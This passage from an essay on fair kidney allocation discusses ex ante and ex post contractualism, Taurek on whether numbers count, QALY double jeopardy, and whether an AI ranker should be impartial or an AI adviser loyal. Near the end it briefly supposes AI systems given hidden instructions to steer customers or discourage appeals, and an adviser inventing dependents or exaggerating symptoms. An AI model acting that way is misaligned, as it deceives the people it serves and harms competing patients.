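| 2 | Each child has a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive in full health and 1,000 known children die |

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child (0.999 × 10), compared with 8 for vaccine 1. Frick concludes that we should choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, because we can tell every child that we did what was best for them given what we knew. We can't say that to the 1,000 known children if we choose vaccine 3, so vaccine 1 is better than vaccine 3. About 1,000 children die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3, but Frick treats the two vaccines differently because with vaccine 3 we know in advance which children will die.

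Judging complaints in advance like this is called the *ex ante* view. It would help Sarah, because if giving her a pair of lungs lowers each of 1,000 other patients' chances of survival by 0.1 percentage points, each of them has a tiny complaint and she has a very large one. Frick used similar reasoning about AIDS in Africa. The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler had argued for spending limited money there on prevention if it saved more lives than treatment, since every life has equal worth.

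Verweij answers from the *ex post* view, which considers people's complaints once the outcome has happened. Someone who dies for lack of lungs has lost everything, even if nobody could have named that person beforehand. Contractualists can let numbers decide between equally strong complaints, and they would then choose prevention whenever it saves more people. Defenders of the *ex ante* view object that the *ex post* view would forbid air travel, because a crash will eventually kill someone on the ground. Verweij grants that such a ban would be absurd, but says contractualists can't explain why without adding up many travellers' smaller benefits, which their theory forbids.

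He also notices a problem with timing. If a committee sets a treatment budget in January because it owes more to patients who are already ill, that reason doesn't apply to someone who falls ill in February, even if that person is just as sick and needs the same drug.

Rüger argues against the *ex ante* view with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass, and the other 25 are reinforced. The villain will either shoot at Zeta's box and kill her, or shoot at the others and injure the 25 people inside, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist should save Zeta, since her complaint is much stronger than anyone else's. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that anyone could be in the weak one. The expected value of each hostage's life is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others.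 The *ex ante* view now implies that we should let him kill whoever is in the weak box, although the only change is that nobody can see who that is.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the preference into an AI. Deleting a column of test results could change which patients the AI saves, even though the patients and their diseases stay the same. Suikkanen likewise objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that *ex ante* views make irrelevant facts about identity morally important, and proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. Tomi Francis thinks the *ex ante* view gives implausibly high priority to identified people, but that the *ex post* view fails to respect the separateness of persons.

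In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska argues that a contractualist owes justification to actual people. We know that an identified patient exists and has a complaint, but we may not know whether anyone will ever be a statistical victim. This gives contractualists a new reason to put identified patients first, one that doesn't depend on Frick's view of risk. The argument gives less support to Sarah's case, since the patients competing with her for lungs were also actual people.

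Verweij finds better support for rescue in solidarity. In 2010, Chile spent between $10 million and $20 million on a 69-day operation to free 33 trapped miners. He argues that abandoning them to fund mine safety would have denied the value of a community standing by its members and their families. But solidarity depends on people seeing the victim as one of their own. A patient with a rare disease may not have a community that supports her in this way, and her popularity should not affect her treatment. He therefore rejects the rule of rescue as a way of allocating scarce medical care.

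### What to maximise

An AI that ignores names and ties still needs a goal. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek rejected even saving as many people as possible, which seems the least controversial choice. In his example, one person needs all of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would flip a coin to decide whether to save the one or the five. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and no one suffers all five losses, so he sees no combined loss that could outweigh the one person's.

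Most philosophers think that numbers do count. A common reply is that the coin flip gives no weight to four of the five, since the odds would be the same if only one of them needed the drug. On the *ex ante* view, numbers also count because patients who don't yet know whether they will find a match in a kidney exchange all have better chances if it arranges as many transplants as possible.

If we apply Taurek's argument to A and B, we can still compare B's 20 years with Ruth's 10, because each is one person's gain. But the calculation that gave Ruth 22 years added her father's benefit to her own, and nobody would experience that total. Someone who rejects adding up gains across people needs another reason to count dependents, such as a duty not to leave a vulnerable person without care.

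People with disabilities and chronic illnesses have a different objection to counting life-years. The American survival score already counts diabetes against a patient, which can put the longest-lasting fifth of kidneys out of reach. The problem grows if an AI also adjusts years for quality. Suppose two patients would each live 20 years with a transplant, and one of them uses a wheelchair. If the AI values a year in a wheelchair at 0.8, that patient gains only 16 adjusted years, and the kidney goes to the other patient. John Harris, in "QALYfying the Value of Life" (1987), called this *double jeopardy*, because someone who already has the misfortune of being disabled then gets lower priority for treatment as a result.

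Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that gave them the best expected life. Even if they would, that rule depends on accurately valuing a year lived with a disability. Healthy people underestimate how happy dialysis patients are, and may make the same mistake about people who use wheelchairs. An AI could avoid that mistake by giving every year of life equal weight. Patients with conditions that shorten life would still be at a disadvantage, and a hospital that objects to this would have to limit how much life expectancy counts.

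### A brother's reasons and an official's

The strongest case for keeping the brother's tie comes from Bernard Williams. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her both because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably have hoped that the first reason would be enough for him.

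Samuel Scheffler explained why in "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997). Valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as giving you special reasons to act. If Ruth's brother thought her illness gave him no more reason to act than a stranger's illness did, it would be odd to say that he valued being her brother. *Eigenism* (2026) instead defends partiality by arguing that a person's identity extends by degrees into their relationships, so that partiality is "recognition of identity rather than a bias". But this makes the brother's choice look more like self-interest, which is a poor basis for deciding who gets a kidney.

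Defenders of impartiality can accept much of this. Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that people often do the most good by looking after those close to them, because they know what those people need and can keep helping them. That explains why Ruth's brother should drive her to dialysis, but not why he should take a kidney from B, who may also have a brother.

Williams's man has no official duty to the other person, whereas someone who allocates kidneys has duties to both patients. This suggests that whether partiality is acceptable depends on a person's role. The brother may offer Ruth his own kidney, as Mary did for Carlos, and may argue her case. An official who gives her the donated kidney because she is his sister misuses a power he holds on behalf of every patient. A doctor is in between. She has special duties to her own patients, but those duties don't justify misreporting their condition.

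Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya make a related distinction in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*. They think policymakers in a humane society should allow exceptions to cost-effectiveness limits in clinical decisions about identified patients, but they are less convinced that national policy should exempt any group of unidentified people from those limits at everyone else's expense. Clinical exceptions also use resources that someone else could have had, so this approach works only if they stay rare and somebody keeps count of them.

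### Which role an AI has

An AI that ranks patients for a hospital or a transplant network has the official's role, so it should leave out personal ties. Deleting the "relative" column from its data may not be enough. If the AI learned from the past choices of a surgeon who favoured patients he liked, it may have learned to favour people who resemble those patients. The hospital would have to test it on pairs of patients who differ only in features the surgeon's favourites shared.

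An AI that advises Ruth's family has a different job. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, and concludes that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it serves unless that would break the law. It warns that companies can give a system hidden instructions. For example, a shopping assistant might steer customers towards a preferred seller when a cheaper offer exists. The family's AI would be disloyal in the same way if the hospital had secretly told it to discourage appeals.

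A loyal adviser could explain the rules to Ruth, point out that her time on dialysis counts, help her look for a living donor and write the best honest appeal. It would not have to tell her brother that B deserves the kidney more, unless he asked what would be fair. But it should not invent a dependent or exaggerate her symptoms, because the people who rank patients rely on those facts and the lie would harm B.

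*Love for Believable AI* (2026) describes an AI with a lasting partiality towards one user, limited by a cap on the total amount of partiality and a floor on how strangers are treated. Such a floor makes sense for attention or warmth, since an AI can be kinder to Ruth without being ruder to B. But it can't protect B when only one of them can have a kidney. The floor also applies to an average difference, which can look acceptable even when one stranger loses everything.

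B's protection has to come from elsewhere, much as a court relies on a judge because each side's lawyer is partial. The body that ranks the patients must be impartial and check what the families tell it. B also needs an adviser as good as Ruth's. If only some families can afford one, those families could get more of the kidneys even if nobody changes the weights. The network should therefore check whether patients with AI advisers get more exceptions than equally sick patients without them.
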